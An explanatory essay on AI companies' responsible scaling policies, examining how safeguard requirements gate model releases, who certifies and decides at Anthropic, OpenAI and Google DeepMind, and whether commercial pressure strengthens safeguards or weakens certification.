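# Safeguards as a condition of AI model release: effects on incentives, safety teams and launch decisions

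## How a safeguard comes to hold up a launch

Several leading AI companies have published policies under which they will hold back a dangerous model until they have safeguards that match the danger. Anthropic (Claude) adopted the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI (ChatGPT) that December and Google DeepMind (Gemini) in May 2024. The companies wrote these policies themselves and can rewrite them, but lawmakers have since drawn on them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that built on company frameworks.

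The template came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In 2023 METR proposed that each developer write down how capable a model its current protections could handle, and when it would stop training or releasing more capable models until the protections were strong enough. METR called such a document a responsible scaling policy, and Anthropic adopted the name. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) credits METR with the framework, although Anthropic's first version took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post on the subject. In that first version, according to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, dated 18 December 2023 in AGORA's archive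 of AI policy documents (*OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*), and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

### What has to happen before release

A release gate is a rule that bars a company from releasing a model until a stated safety condition holds. In the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so the rule does not cover ordinary misuse. For a model at the next level up, "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

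"High" and "Critical" are capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stricter safeguards once a model reaches them or the company can no longer rule out that it has. Companies define these levels in words rather than test scores. Anthropic sets one at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry is close to this, but the two companies measure "help" against different baselines. Anthropic compares what attackers with funding and up to a year could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023, while OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021.

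A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model. Some safeguards control how a model is used. The best known is the classifier guard, a separate model that checks what users type and what the main model answers, and blocks dangerous content. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Anthropic groups both kinds into numbered standards, and first activated AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, in May 2025. Work on this scale takes planning, because Anthropic expected the security half of ASL-3 alone to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security and related tasks.

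Before a launch can go ahead, someone has to certify that the model's safeguards meet the required standard. Companies usually do this in-house, and certification rests on argument as much as on measurement. To certify its deployment safeguards under ASL-3, Anthropic had to argue that it had mapped the ways an adversary could misuse the model, that it had several layers of defence against them, that expert attackers had failed to get consistent and seriously dangerous help from the model, and that the company would notice and repair any breach quickly.

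Tests of the capability may also show neither that a model's risk is low nor that it is high, which puts the model in the grey zone. In 2025 Anthropic expected that some models might stay there for "a substantial period". By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was an example. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

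### A schedule with invented numbers

Whether any of this delays a launch depends on what other work must finish first. In project management, the critical path is the chain of tasks that determines the earliest possible finish date. A day's delay on that path delays the launch by a day. Other tasks have slack, which is how long they can slip without delaying the launch.

In a hypothetical case, a company finishes training a model on day 0. The interface, servers and pricing will be ready on day 20. The model has crossed a capability threshold, so it needs safeguards that take 35 days to build, test and certify. Once on sale, the model will bring in $10 million in revenue a day. The company will launch on day 20 or on the day the safeguards are finished, whichever is later.

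| Safeguard work starts | Safeguards finish | Launch | Delay | Slack | Revenue put off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Day 35 | Day 35 | 15 days | none | $150 million |
| 10 days before training ends | Day 25 | Day 25 | 5 days | none | $50 million |
| 15 days before | Day 20 | Day 20 | none | none | none |
| 20 days before | Day 15 | Day 20 | none | 5 days | none |

Each day earlier that the safeguard team starts saves the company $10 million, up to 15 days before the end of training. Starting earlier than that helps only if something is delayed. Working faster has the same limit. If the team starts on day 0 and cuts its work from 35 days to 20, the company saves the full $150 million. Cutting it to 10 days saves no more, because the launch then depends on when the product is ready.

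Nobody knows before training ends whether the finished model will cross the threshold, so a company that starts early may build safeguards it doesn't need. Suppose it puts the chance of crossing at one in five. Starting early then saves an average of $30 million in delay costs, but the safeguards turn out to be unnecessary four times out of five. On those figures, starting early is worthwhile if the safeguards cost less than $37.5 million to build. The limit is higher if the company can reuse them on a later model. That is realistic, since OpenAI expects that most of its deployments may need few new safeguards beyond those it built for earlier ones. Gates of this kind should therefore affect a company most the first time it crosses a given threshold.

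The $150 million probably overestimates what the company loses. Some of the revenue is delayed rather than lost, and some of the customers were already paying for the previous model. Revenue from the days of delay is permanently lost mainly if the model has a fixed shelf life, for instance because a rival's release will overtake it on the same date no matter when the company launches. But a late launch can also lose customers to a competitor permanently, and a daily revenue figure leaves that out.

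It also matters which task comes last. Suppose 25 of the 35 days go to building the safeguard and 10 to testing and certifying it. If work starts on day 0, the builders finish on day 25, when the launch is already five days late. Although building took longer, only faster testing and certification can now shorten the delay, and each day saved is worth $10 million.

### Five ways to get the days back

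A company in this position can build safeguards faster by hiring, starting early, and using simpler measures that do the same job. OpenAI commits to starting safeguard work when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding that it has. Anthropic published an outline of its planned ASL-3 protections in October 2024, seven months before it activated them. The outline included real-time classifiers backed by slower, more thorough monitoring, and a procedure for patching newly found workarounds. Anthropic's 2025 policy also let the company use interim measures, such as switching to a weaker model for one risky subject, as long as they gave the same level of assurance as the full standard. Among measures that met the safety criteria, the company would choose those that changed the customer's experience least.

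A company can test less, because the policies set what the tests must show, not how long they must run. Anthropic notes that its requirement for red-teaming, in which experts attack the safeguards to find holes, does not specify a number of hours, a level of access or a pass mark. OpenAI decides for each deployment how to measure each safeguard and what mark it must reach. A team that cut ten days of attacks to four might well stay within either policy, but it might miss a hole that takes an expert a week to find.

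The company can also find that the model lacks the capability, in which case the safeguard requirement doesn't block the launch. All $150 million then depends on a measurement. Anthropic's 2025 policy made this finding harder to reach by requiring the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Uncertain cases therefore got the stricter safeguards. OpenAI's framework has no such default. Its finding draws on automated tests with preset cutoffs and on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and its reviewers can order deeper testing if the first round leaves them unsure.

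The company can lower the standard, most simply by amending its policy. Anthropic did this close to a launch when it narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to guard against, in the same month that it first activated ASL-3. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies also each have a clause that applies if a competitor goes ahead without comparable protections. Anthropic reserved the right to relax its requirements in that case, provided it acknowledged the overall level of risk and pressed the US government to act. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if it can rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than that competitor.

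Finally, the company can release to fewer users. A vetted customer with a contract and a monitored account is a smaller risk than an anonymous one, so it needs less filtering. Anthropic's policy allowed versions with reduced safeguards for trusted users if other controls gave equivalent assurance, and OpenAI lists trust in the people who get access as one of the possible arguments that a model is safe against misuse. A limited launch brings in only part of the revenue. If vetted customers would make up a fifth of the invented company's sales, launching early to them brings in $30 million over the 15 days.

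A company can bring the launch back to day 20 by building the safeguard faster, testing less thoroughly, finding that the model lacks the relevant capability, or lowering its standard. Its revenue figures don't show which of these it did. Only someone who has seen the tests and the safeguards can tell, and companies differ in who that person reports to.

### Measuring, building and certifying

When a model's release depends on safeguards, someone has to measure what the model can do, someone has to build the safeguards, and someone has to certify that they are good enough. These jobs are often all called "safety work", and in a small company the same few people might do all three, but they put a person in different positions when a launch is late. Someone who measures capability can remove the requirement by finding that the model isn't yet capable enough to need the safeguards. A builder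 can shorten the delay by working faster. A certifier can shorten it only by rushing the review, and one who also built the safeguards is judging their own work.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Under version 2.2 of the policy, in force from May 2025 until February 2026, Anthropic first ran a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested in full. A model qualified if it performed as though it had been trained with at least four times the compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated. Anthropic then had to assess it fully, ideally within about a month. The testers used versions of the model without safety training, because an attacker might steal the model or find a way around that training. The six-month interval was three months until October 2024. Anthropic lengthened it after finishing one round of tests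 three days late, saying it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.

Anthropic recorded the results in a Capability Report. If the model needed ASL-3, Anthropic also set out the protections in a Safeguards Report and argued that they met the standard. It ran further tests, to check that the model did not need protections stronger than ASL-3, in parallel with the safeguard work to keep them off the critical path.

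Both reports went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decided whether the model was safely below the thresholds, whether the safeguards were sufficient, and whether to release the model. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the report behind it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, but neither body had a vote on the release. The chief executive and the officer could find on their own that Anthropic had met the policy's standard, but they could not lower that standard without the board, which had to approve any changes they proposed. The officer also made the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy.

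The two shared the decision, so either could presumably stop a launch by refusing. Anthropic did not write down what would happen if they disagreed, or who appoints the officer. Staff who thought the company was breaking the policy could tell the officer anonymously, and complaints about the officer's own conduct could go to board members. About once a year, an outside reviewer was to check whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

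Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a lightly amended version from that April, separates what the company will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Decision rights changed less than the commitments did. Under version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, the chief executive and the officer still make the final determination. They now consider a Risk Report, which covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and some internal ones and appears every three to six months instead of with each launch. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

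Version 2.2 required that the board and the trust be told of the decision before the company moved forward, but they are now told "promptly" after the two decision-makers have approved a report. They have gained a veto in one situation, since both bodies must explicitly approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its own models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers.

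### Who decides at OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI adopted the same two documents, a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report, and noted the parallel with Anthropic's policy. Unlike Anthropic, it put a committee between the people who do the work and the people who decide. The first version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, had already assigned the evaluations to a Preparedness team, which would report regularly to a Safety Advisory Group. In the 2025 version, that group is a cross-functional body of OpenAI leaders. It reads the Capabilities Report and determines whether the model has crossed a threshold or whether more research is needed. It then reads the Safeguards Report and can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. The group is to keep its demands "as targeted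 and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

These are recommendations. OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to launch and whether to accept any remaining risk. It can decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, whose decisions are final within the group. The same leadership is responsible for resourcing the safeguards. The decision-making rules therefore allow a chief executive facing a 15-day delay to pay for more people to build the safeguards, overrule the advisers who find them inadequate, or wait.

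The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board sits above the chief executive and can review decisions and call for reports. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course where necessary. Anthropic's board had less formal power under version 2.2 of the company's policy, which gave directors information about a release but no right to undo it. However, Anthropic had a second decision-maker alongside the chief executive, which OpenAI lacks. How much either difference matters depends on whether anyone uses these powers, and when, since a board can reverse little once a model has launched.

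OpenAI has been changing these arrangements during 2026. In May it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after a model named Astra had come near the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI still used the existing thresholds, and on 1 September it judged in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

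The gates are also moving earlier in a model's life. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model passes from research to internal use and another before public release. Such gates can delay training or internal use as well as a launch, so safeguard work that once had time to spare may no longer have it. OpenAI adds that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the 2025 framework the group reviewed every deployment in scope. This could mean that the group's role has been weakened, or only that the blog post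 was worded imprecisely.

### Who decides at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached one goes on general release only after a corporate governance body has judged its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The bodies that approve the company's plans for such models include Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The company names no officer with a personal duty to approve or refuse a release and sets out no procedure for overruling a council, so an outsider can't tell who has authority over a council that refuses.

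## The case that release gates align profit with safety

Executives have the final say over a launch at Anthropic and OpenAI. Supporters of release gates think the people who build the safeguards, most of whom lack that authority, still gain influence because the company can't earn revenue from a model until their work is done.

Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, made this argument in a May 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He said that once Anthropic had its policy, its safety teams were under "the same pressure as our product teams", because the company could earn nothing from a model that needed ASL-3 until it could deploy that model safely. Without a gate, a safety team competes for staff and attention with teams that bring in money. A gate makes that money depend on the safety team too, so even an executive who cares only about revenue has a reason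 to give the safety team what it needs.

Joseph also liked that the gate depends on results rather than effort. A company can keep a promise to spend a certain amount on safety without making anything safer. Under a gate, he said, the question is "Did we succeed?" When Anthropic announced the policy in September 2023, it promised not to deploy an ASL-3 model if world-class red-teamers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse, and pointed out that this went further than promising to do red-teaming. OpenAI explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it likewise uses its Safeguards Reports to verify that safeguards are effective.

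A product team usually works towards a date that managers can move, but Anthropic's safety teams had to be ready whenever a model acquired a particular capability. Joseph, whose own team's progress determined when that would happen, said that someone from one of the safety teams asked him about it every week. Each improvement in training brings the safety team's deadline closer, and the team can't negotiate a later one. But if dangerous capabilities turn out to be ten years away rather than two, the company avoids paying for expensive protections long before it needs them.

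To get some warning, Anthropic tested for milder abilities than the ones it feared. Joseph called the feared abilities "red lines" and the milder ones "yellow lines". One early test was whether a model could build a worm that spreads to undefended machines, which is much easier than building one that spreads across the internet while people try to stop it. The gap between the two lines is the time the safety teams have left to finish their work. Joseph said a gap of one week's training would be "really scary", and that Anthropic had set its tests to leave more room than that. Anthropic ran the tests partway through training Claude 3, and Joseph's team planned around them so that it wouldn't have to stop training just because a test was late.

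This is one executive's account, from a year before Anthropic first activated ASL-3. It is decent evidence that staff expected the gate to be enforced and planned accordingly, but weaker evidence that the safeguards improved. The main evidence on whether the safeguards improved is the classifier guards that Anthropic built later.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already recommended using a gate in this way in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023). He advised other companies to turn their safety protocols into product and research requirements, and to make clear to staff that missing a safety deadline would affect both training and launches. Amodei had spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months, and one co-founder had spent half of theirs, which he thought showed employees that the leadership was serious. Several safety and security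 teams then had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3.

### The original goals

Release gates were meant from the start to make companies better at safety. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR wrote that such a policy commits a developer to succeeding at protective measures if it wants to keep scaling past a dangerous point. METR also expected writing the policy to show a company which protections to work on first.

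Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, has since described three goals he had for these policies. He wanted developers to work on protections with urgency and focus. He also wanted a testbed for practices that governments could later require, and more agreement about the risks and how to reduce them. Getting companies to pause AI development voluntarily was not a core goal, although many critics at the time assumed it was.

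For the first of these goals, Karnofsky's mechanism requires less of a company than Joseph's does. Joseph's depends on the company actually holding back a launch, or at least on its staff thinking it would. Karnofsky thought the commitment didn't have to be ironclad, because a company that has publicly said safe development requires a certain standard will work to avoid the embarrassment of falling short. This mechanism could survive a few exceptions. But embarrassment depends on outsiders finding out and caring, and it might be small compared with the revenue from a major model.

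Anthropic described its own hopes in similar terms when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It had wanted an "internal forcing function" that would make safeguards' importance clear to a large and growing organisation by requiring them for training and launching models. It had also hoped to present evidence of danger to governments and other companies when models reached capability thresholds, and that governments would help with the hardest safeguards by the time it needed them. Anthropic concluded that the policy did lead it to develop stronger safeguards, but that its hopes for consensus and government help had mostly not worked out. This is a self-assessment, although the company's willingness to report the failures makes the claimed success somewhat more credible.

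METR also wanted the policies to appeal to people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was. Someone who expects catastrophic capabilities soon gets a promise of protections, while someone who thinks the worry is premature gives up little until tests show otherwise. Joseph saw the same advantage. This makes gates easier to adopt, but some people may agree to a gate because they expect it never to apply to them, and their support is least reliable once a model crosses a threshold.

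Some supporters expected large benefits. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the intellectual content and design of responsible scaling policies, suggested in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that a very good policy might cut risk tenfold if developers implemented it effectively. A commenter called the figure "wild". A participant in the online dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* thought fivefold more realistic. The same participant described Anthropic's policy as an IOU on the most important questions. Both figures are guesses about good policies, not estimates for the ones companies had adopted. Christiano mainly worried about whether developers would adopt good policies and carry them out.

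### Four premises

Joseph's argument depends on four premises:

- People inside the company believe the gate will hold.
- The standard measures real safety.
- The company can build the safeguards in time.
- Building them is cheaper than evading the rule.

Months before a launch, managers will give the safety team extra staff only if they expect missing safeguards to stop the launch. If they don't, they will plan for the product's launch date and treat the safeguards as something to finish if there is time. The safety team then has to ask for resources as a favour, as it would without a release gate.

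Joseph gave several reasons to think that Anthropic would follow its release gate. The board had formally adopted it, so ignoring it would take the agreement of the board, the leadership and the staff. He said he would refuse to train a model in breach of the policy, and he thought his team would refuse if he asked them to. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was less confident. When Wiblin asked on Twitter for people's biggest reservations, the most common answer was that the policy wasn't legally binding. He also brought up OpenAI, whose non-profit board had a lot of formal power but, in his account, gave way in a crisis to the views of staff and possibly of investors and the public. That example complicates Joseph's argument, which relies heavily on employees. They can stop a chief executive from breaking a safety rule, but if they want the company to press ahead, they can also overwhelm a board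 that is trying to enforce it.

**The standard measures real safety.** Asking "Did we succeed?" is useful only if success means that the model is safe to release. A company can misjudge this when it tests the model's capabilities or its safeguards.

Joseph's biggest reservation about Anthropic's policy was that capability testers might miss a dangerous ability that a better researcher would have found. The gate would then not block the release, and nobody would feel pressure to build safeguards. It is also very hard to show that testers have tried hard enough. METR gave a related warning in 2023, that the science of these tests was very new and nobody could be sure of catching early signs of danger without constant false alarms.

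An error in testing the safeguards instead pushes the team towards passing a faulty test, because the launch still has to wait for a pass. The company could end up with a filter that withstands its own red-teamers but fails against a determined attacker. Wiblin noted that Anthropic's standards included words such as "unlikely" and "substantial", which leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies them. Joseph accepted this criticism. He hoped to make the policy more concrete over time, but worried that a very precise rule could turn out to be wrong and that changing it would damage the company's credibility.

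**The safeguards can be built in time.** Pressure helps most when people roughly know how to do the work. In 2023 Amodei expected ASL-3 to need research breakthroughs, because he wanted deployed models never to reveal information that increased the risk from these weapons, even to expert red-teamers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2025 *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said he thought Anthropic could deploy such models safely and keep them commercially viable by blocking a very narrow range of tasks. Anthropic activated ASL-3 that May and later judged that it had done this at reasonable cost. The premise seems to have held at the first serious threshold, at least by the company's own assessment.

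Profit and safety may not stay aligned at the next release gate. Anthropic said in 2026 that the strongest protections in its earlier policy might be impossible without collective action. It cited, as an example, a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable cyber institutions was "currently not possible".

Two years earlier, Wiblin had put a version of this problem to Joseph, in which Anthropic needs protection against state hackers that nobody knows how to provide, while less careful companies keep releasing models. Wiblin expected strong pressure to weaken the policy. Joseph answered that Anthropic should pause, put all its effort into safety and security, and explain the danger to governments and other companies. He accepted that this could make the company fail, but said it was one of many risks of failure that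 companies face. He was also optimistic that the case for a wider pause would be much clearer by then.

If Joseph is right about what Anthropic would do, the gate still prevents a dangerous release. But it no longer aligns profit with safety, because no affordable amount of safety work would let the company launch. The company then has a commercial interest in getting rid of the gate.

Safeguards can be expensive even when a company knows how to build them. In 2026 OpenAI reported that tighter security for the environments in which it trains and tests models had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had also paused some research use of frontier models immediately after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI accepted the cost and delays, but partly in response to a breach that had already happened, so this is limited evidence about what a company will do when a release gate is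 the only reason to act.

**Building is cheaper than evading.** Lost revenue gives a company a reason to get past the gate, but doesn't determine how. Suppose the hypothetical company facing a $150 million delay could avoid it by spending $25 million on good safeguards. Alternatively, it could run weak tests and approve poor safeguards for almost nothing. If someone exposed this, it would lose $300 million in business and penalties. With a 5% chance of exposure, evasion costs $15 million on average and is the cheaper option. With a 10% chance it costs $30 million, so building is cheaper. (The break-even chance is about 8%.)

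The size of the delay doesn't affect which option is cheaper. If the launch were worth twice as much, the company would be more eager to avoid the delay, but at a 5% chance of exposure it would still do so by evading the rule. More commercial pressure therefore improves safeguards only if evasion is already the more expensive option. This financial comparison leaves out people who would refuse to cheat no matter how much money it saved, and Joseph thought Anthropic had many of them.

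The checks around a gate therefore matter a great deal to the incentive argument. Joseph mentioned whistleblower protections, a team that checks whether colleagues ran the tests properly, and published accounts of the results. Each makes evasion harder or more likely to be discovered.

METR's proposed escape clause also discourages developers from openly setting the rule aside. It would let a developer continue scaling if rivals' scaling posed unacceptable risks and the developer had exhausted other ways to prevent them, but the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. The clause does little to deter a company from quietly approving inadequate safeguards, because that company never has to make this admission. Neither METR nor Joseph regarded company policies as a substitute for regulation, and Joseph thought that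 very strict requirements would ultimately need regulation.

### The race to the top

A gate can put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals don't have one. METR recognised in 2023 that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones moved as fast as they could. Supporters hoped to avoid this by getting the whole industry to adopt gates, in what Anthropic calls a "race to the top".

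Amodei (2023) used the phrase in Senate testimony in July 2023, before Anthropic had published its policy, when discussing the safety measures in Claude 2. He hoped these would inspire others in the industry to raise their standards. In September, Anthropic applied the idea to release gates, suggesting that if all the leading developers adopted them, they could compete directly to solve safety problems. By November, Amodei wanted countries as well as companies to build on each other's frameworks.

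The weaker claim in this argument is that companies will copy each other's safety policies. The stronger claim is that they will then compete to build better safeguards. If every developer needs adequate protections before launch, whoever finishes them first can sell first, so good safety engineering becomes a commercial advantage.

One early objection to Anthropic's announcement was that it didn't explain which incentive would drive a race to the top. Customers could demand safer models, or regulators could require them, and both seem to have more historical precedent. Anthropic's policy appears to rely mainly on a company's wish to keep scaling, and the company mostly evaluates its own results against the thresholds. This produces a race to the top only if companies face similar standards. Otherwise, the same commercial incentive encourages a company to set itself a lower standard so it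 can get to market sooner.

Anthropic replies that other companies did follow, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had similar frameworks within eight months. Around the Paris AI summit in early 2025, Anthropic welcomed commitments from more than 16 frontier companies to follow safety and security plans. It has also said that some companies have introduced bioweapons classifiers similar to its own, which suggests that they copied some of the safeguards as well as the written frameworks.

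This is fairly good evidence that gates spread, but it is harder to say how much Anthropic's example caused the spread. In September 2023, METR was already consulting several parties about these policies and thought it realistic that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong one within a few months. Politicians in Britain and California had also started talking about responsible scaling. Some companies might have adopted a framework anyway, to satisfy governments or because METR persuaded them. Similar documents also don't show that companies are competing to improve their safeguards.

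Karnofsky has moved away from expecting companies to compete over the text of their policies. He now thinks it more likely that companies with committed staff will do good work in practice, and that others will feel pressure to match the parts people can see. Reputation is therefore a plausible incentive for companies to compete on safety. But it probably works better for published risk assessments than for the thoroughness of private red-teaming, which outsiders find much harder to compare.

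The race could also reverse if companies invoke their clauses about less careful competitors. Joseph said Anthropic saw its clause as a last resort, not as a response to falling behind commercially. Even so, once a less careful rival has taken the lead, staff have less reason to believe that unfinished safeguards will delay their own company's launch.

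## The case that release gates put pressure on the certificate

Critics of release gates worry at least as much about companies that don't think they are cheating as about those that knowingly run weak tests to avoid a $150 million delay. Launching a day earlier is worth the same to a company whether engineers finished the safeguard sooner or reviewers made the certificate easier to get. Commercial pressure therefore gives managers a reason to fund the engineers' work and a reason to hope that the reviewers will approve it.

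Joseph saw an advantage in safety teams facing the same pressure as product teams. This argument is more convincing for the people who build safeguards than for those who certify them. A good test will expose a bad filter that was built in a rush, but there is usually no further check before launch if the certification itself was rushed.

The company also controls each stage of certification. Until 2026 Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures kept risks "below acceptable levels". It set those levels itself, organised the tests and judged the results. GovAI thinks that even under the 2026 version, which adds more public reporting, the company will in effect be "grading its own homework".

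### The price of another 15 days

Suppose the invented company started early, so its safeguards and its product are both ready on day 20. The safeguards have passed every test so far. The head of testing thinks that 15 more days of expert attacks would catch a serious fault with a probability of 10%. For that chance, the company would have to put off $150 million in revenue. If an uncaught fault would cost the company an amount L, the extra testing saves it 0.1 × L on average, so waiting pays only if:

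0.1 × L > $150 million, which means L > $1.5 billion

A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore launch on day 20 unless it expects an uncaught fault to cost it more than $1.5 billion in lost customers, lawsuits, fines and repairs. That figure is an average over all uncaught faults, including those that nobody exploits and those that nobody traces back to the model. If only one uncaught fault in five costs the company anything, those faults have to cost it more than $7.5 billion each on average.

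This sum leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose an uncaught fault would cost the company $500 million on average and everyone else $5 billion. Waiting costs the company $150 million and saves it an average of $50 million, so the company launches. But the extra testing would save the company and everyone else a combined $550 million on average, so waiting is better overall unless users lose a lot by getting the model 15 days late. The mismatch is worst for the disasters that release gates exist to prevent, because those could cost hundreds of billions of dollars and a company can't lose more than it is worth.

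Unlike the earlier choice between building safeguards and evading the rule, this one depends on how much the model earns, because the extra testing delays the launch. If the model earned $20 million a day, the company would launch on day 20 unless it feared a loss of more than $3 billion. A more successful company probably also has more to lose from a scandal, which might partly offset the pressure to launch sooner. When a rival's release is approaching, waiting costs the company more but a fault would cost about the same, so nothing offsets the added pressure.

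The 10% is a guess, usually made by someone who works for the company. If the head of testing had guessed 5%, the break-even loss would again be $3 billion.

### How an honest reviewer becomes too lenient

A wrong pass is harder for a company to notice than a delay, because the fault may never come to light. Suppose a cautious certifier insists on the extra 15 days at every launch. Over ten launches, this costs the company $1.5 billion and catches one serious fault on average. In the other nine, colleagues see a $150 million delay in which testing found nothing. A quicker certifier never asks for more time and lets through a serious fault about once in ten launches. If one in five of those faults comes to light, the quicker certifier will approve 50 launches on average before anyone knows of a mistake. Managers will probably conclude that the quicker certifier has better judgement. The certifier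 may well agree, because every uneventful launch seems to confirm that the shorter tests were enough.

Outside researchers reduce this problem when they break a filter and publish the result. But someone who finds a way past one while trying to make a weapon has a strong reason to keep it secret.

Uncertain evidence makes leniency easier because honest reviewers can read it in more than one way, including one that lets the launch go ahead. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised controlled trial.

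When evidence is this thin, the conclusion depends heavily on who interprets it. In a May 2025 entry in his forum thread, *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic could rule out that Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than Opus 4, also needed ASL-3. He noted that models already far exceeded expert virologists on some of the best proxy tests. He also thought that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to have crossed the threshold, and that their safeguards were much worse. If he was right, companies with similarly capable models reached different conclusions about what protections they needed.

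Anthropic's 2025 policy addressed part of this problem by treating a model as over the threshold when reviewers were unsure. Pressure can still affect how unsure a reviewer claims to be. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of the higher thresholds, although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. The default also didn't apply to judging whether the safeguards were good enough.

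A slight bias towards approval at each step can change the certification decision. Anthropic had to make four arguments to certify its ASL-3 deployment safeguards. Suppose a neutral reviewer would accept each argument 80% of the time, and one who is keen to launch would accept each 90% of the time. If the four judgements are independent, the neutral reviewer would certify the safeguards 41% of the time and the keen one 66%. A colleague who checked any one of the keen reviewer's judgements would probably find it reasonable.

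Builders and testers may also start trying to pass the test instead of reducing the danger. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to score well on it. A team that knows which attacks the red-teamers usually try can pass by blocking those attacks, so a pass is weak evidence that the model can withstand others.

Karnofsky expects this kind of "goodharting" when the people who have to implement a safeguard find it broadly unreasonable. They may work hard to meet the requirement as written while losing sight of its purpose. For example, engineers who think a biology filter blocks too many harmless questions might tune it to the weakest setting that passes. A stricter standard can then produce a worse safeguard than a moderate standard that staff believe in.

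A company can also neglect useful work because the work isn't in its standard, even if staff take the standard seriously. Karnofsky worries that the focus on protecting model weights under ASL-3 led Anthropic to underinvest in duller security improvements, many of which would help against a wider range of threats. Tougher enforcement of ASL-3 wouldn't have solved this, because the staff he describes were already working hard to meet it.

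### The sceptics' prediction

In a 2025 entry, Greenblatt mainly criticized Anthropic for weakening its ASL-3 security requirement just before announcing that ASL-3 was in place. A commenter in the forum debate that followed was more cynical, and had more or less assumed that responsible scaling policies were public relations. If a policy ever stopped a company from releasing a model it wanted to release, the commenter expected the company to quickly revise either the policy or the tests, so that the model no longer triggered the unwanted safeguards. Anthropic's change seemed to confirm this. The commenter saw the company's public log of policy changes as weaker evidence against this view, since a company that planned to bend its rules would have little reason to keep one.

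Anthropic's 2026 rewrite gives some further support to the sceptics' prediction that a company would give way on whatever blocked its next release. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary on the rewrite, lists among the commitments Anthropic abandoned one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. But GovAI found that the company had weakened its commitments about future safeguards and left its existing ones in place, which is less than the sceptics predicted.

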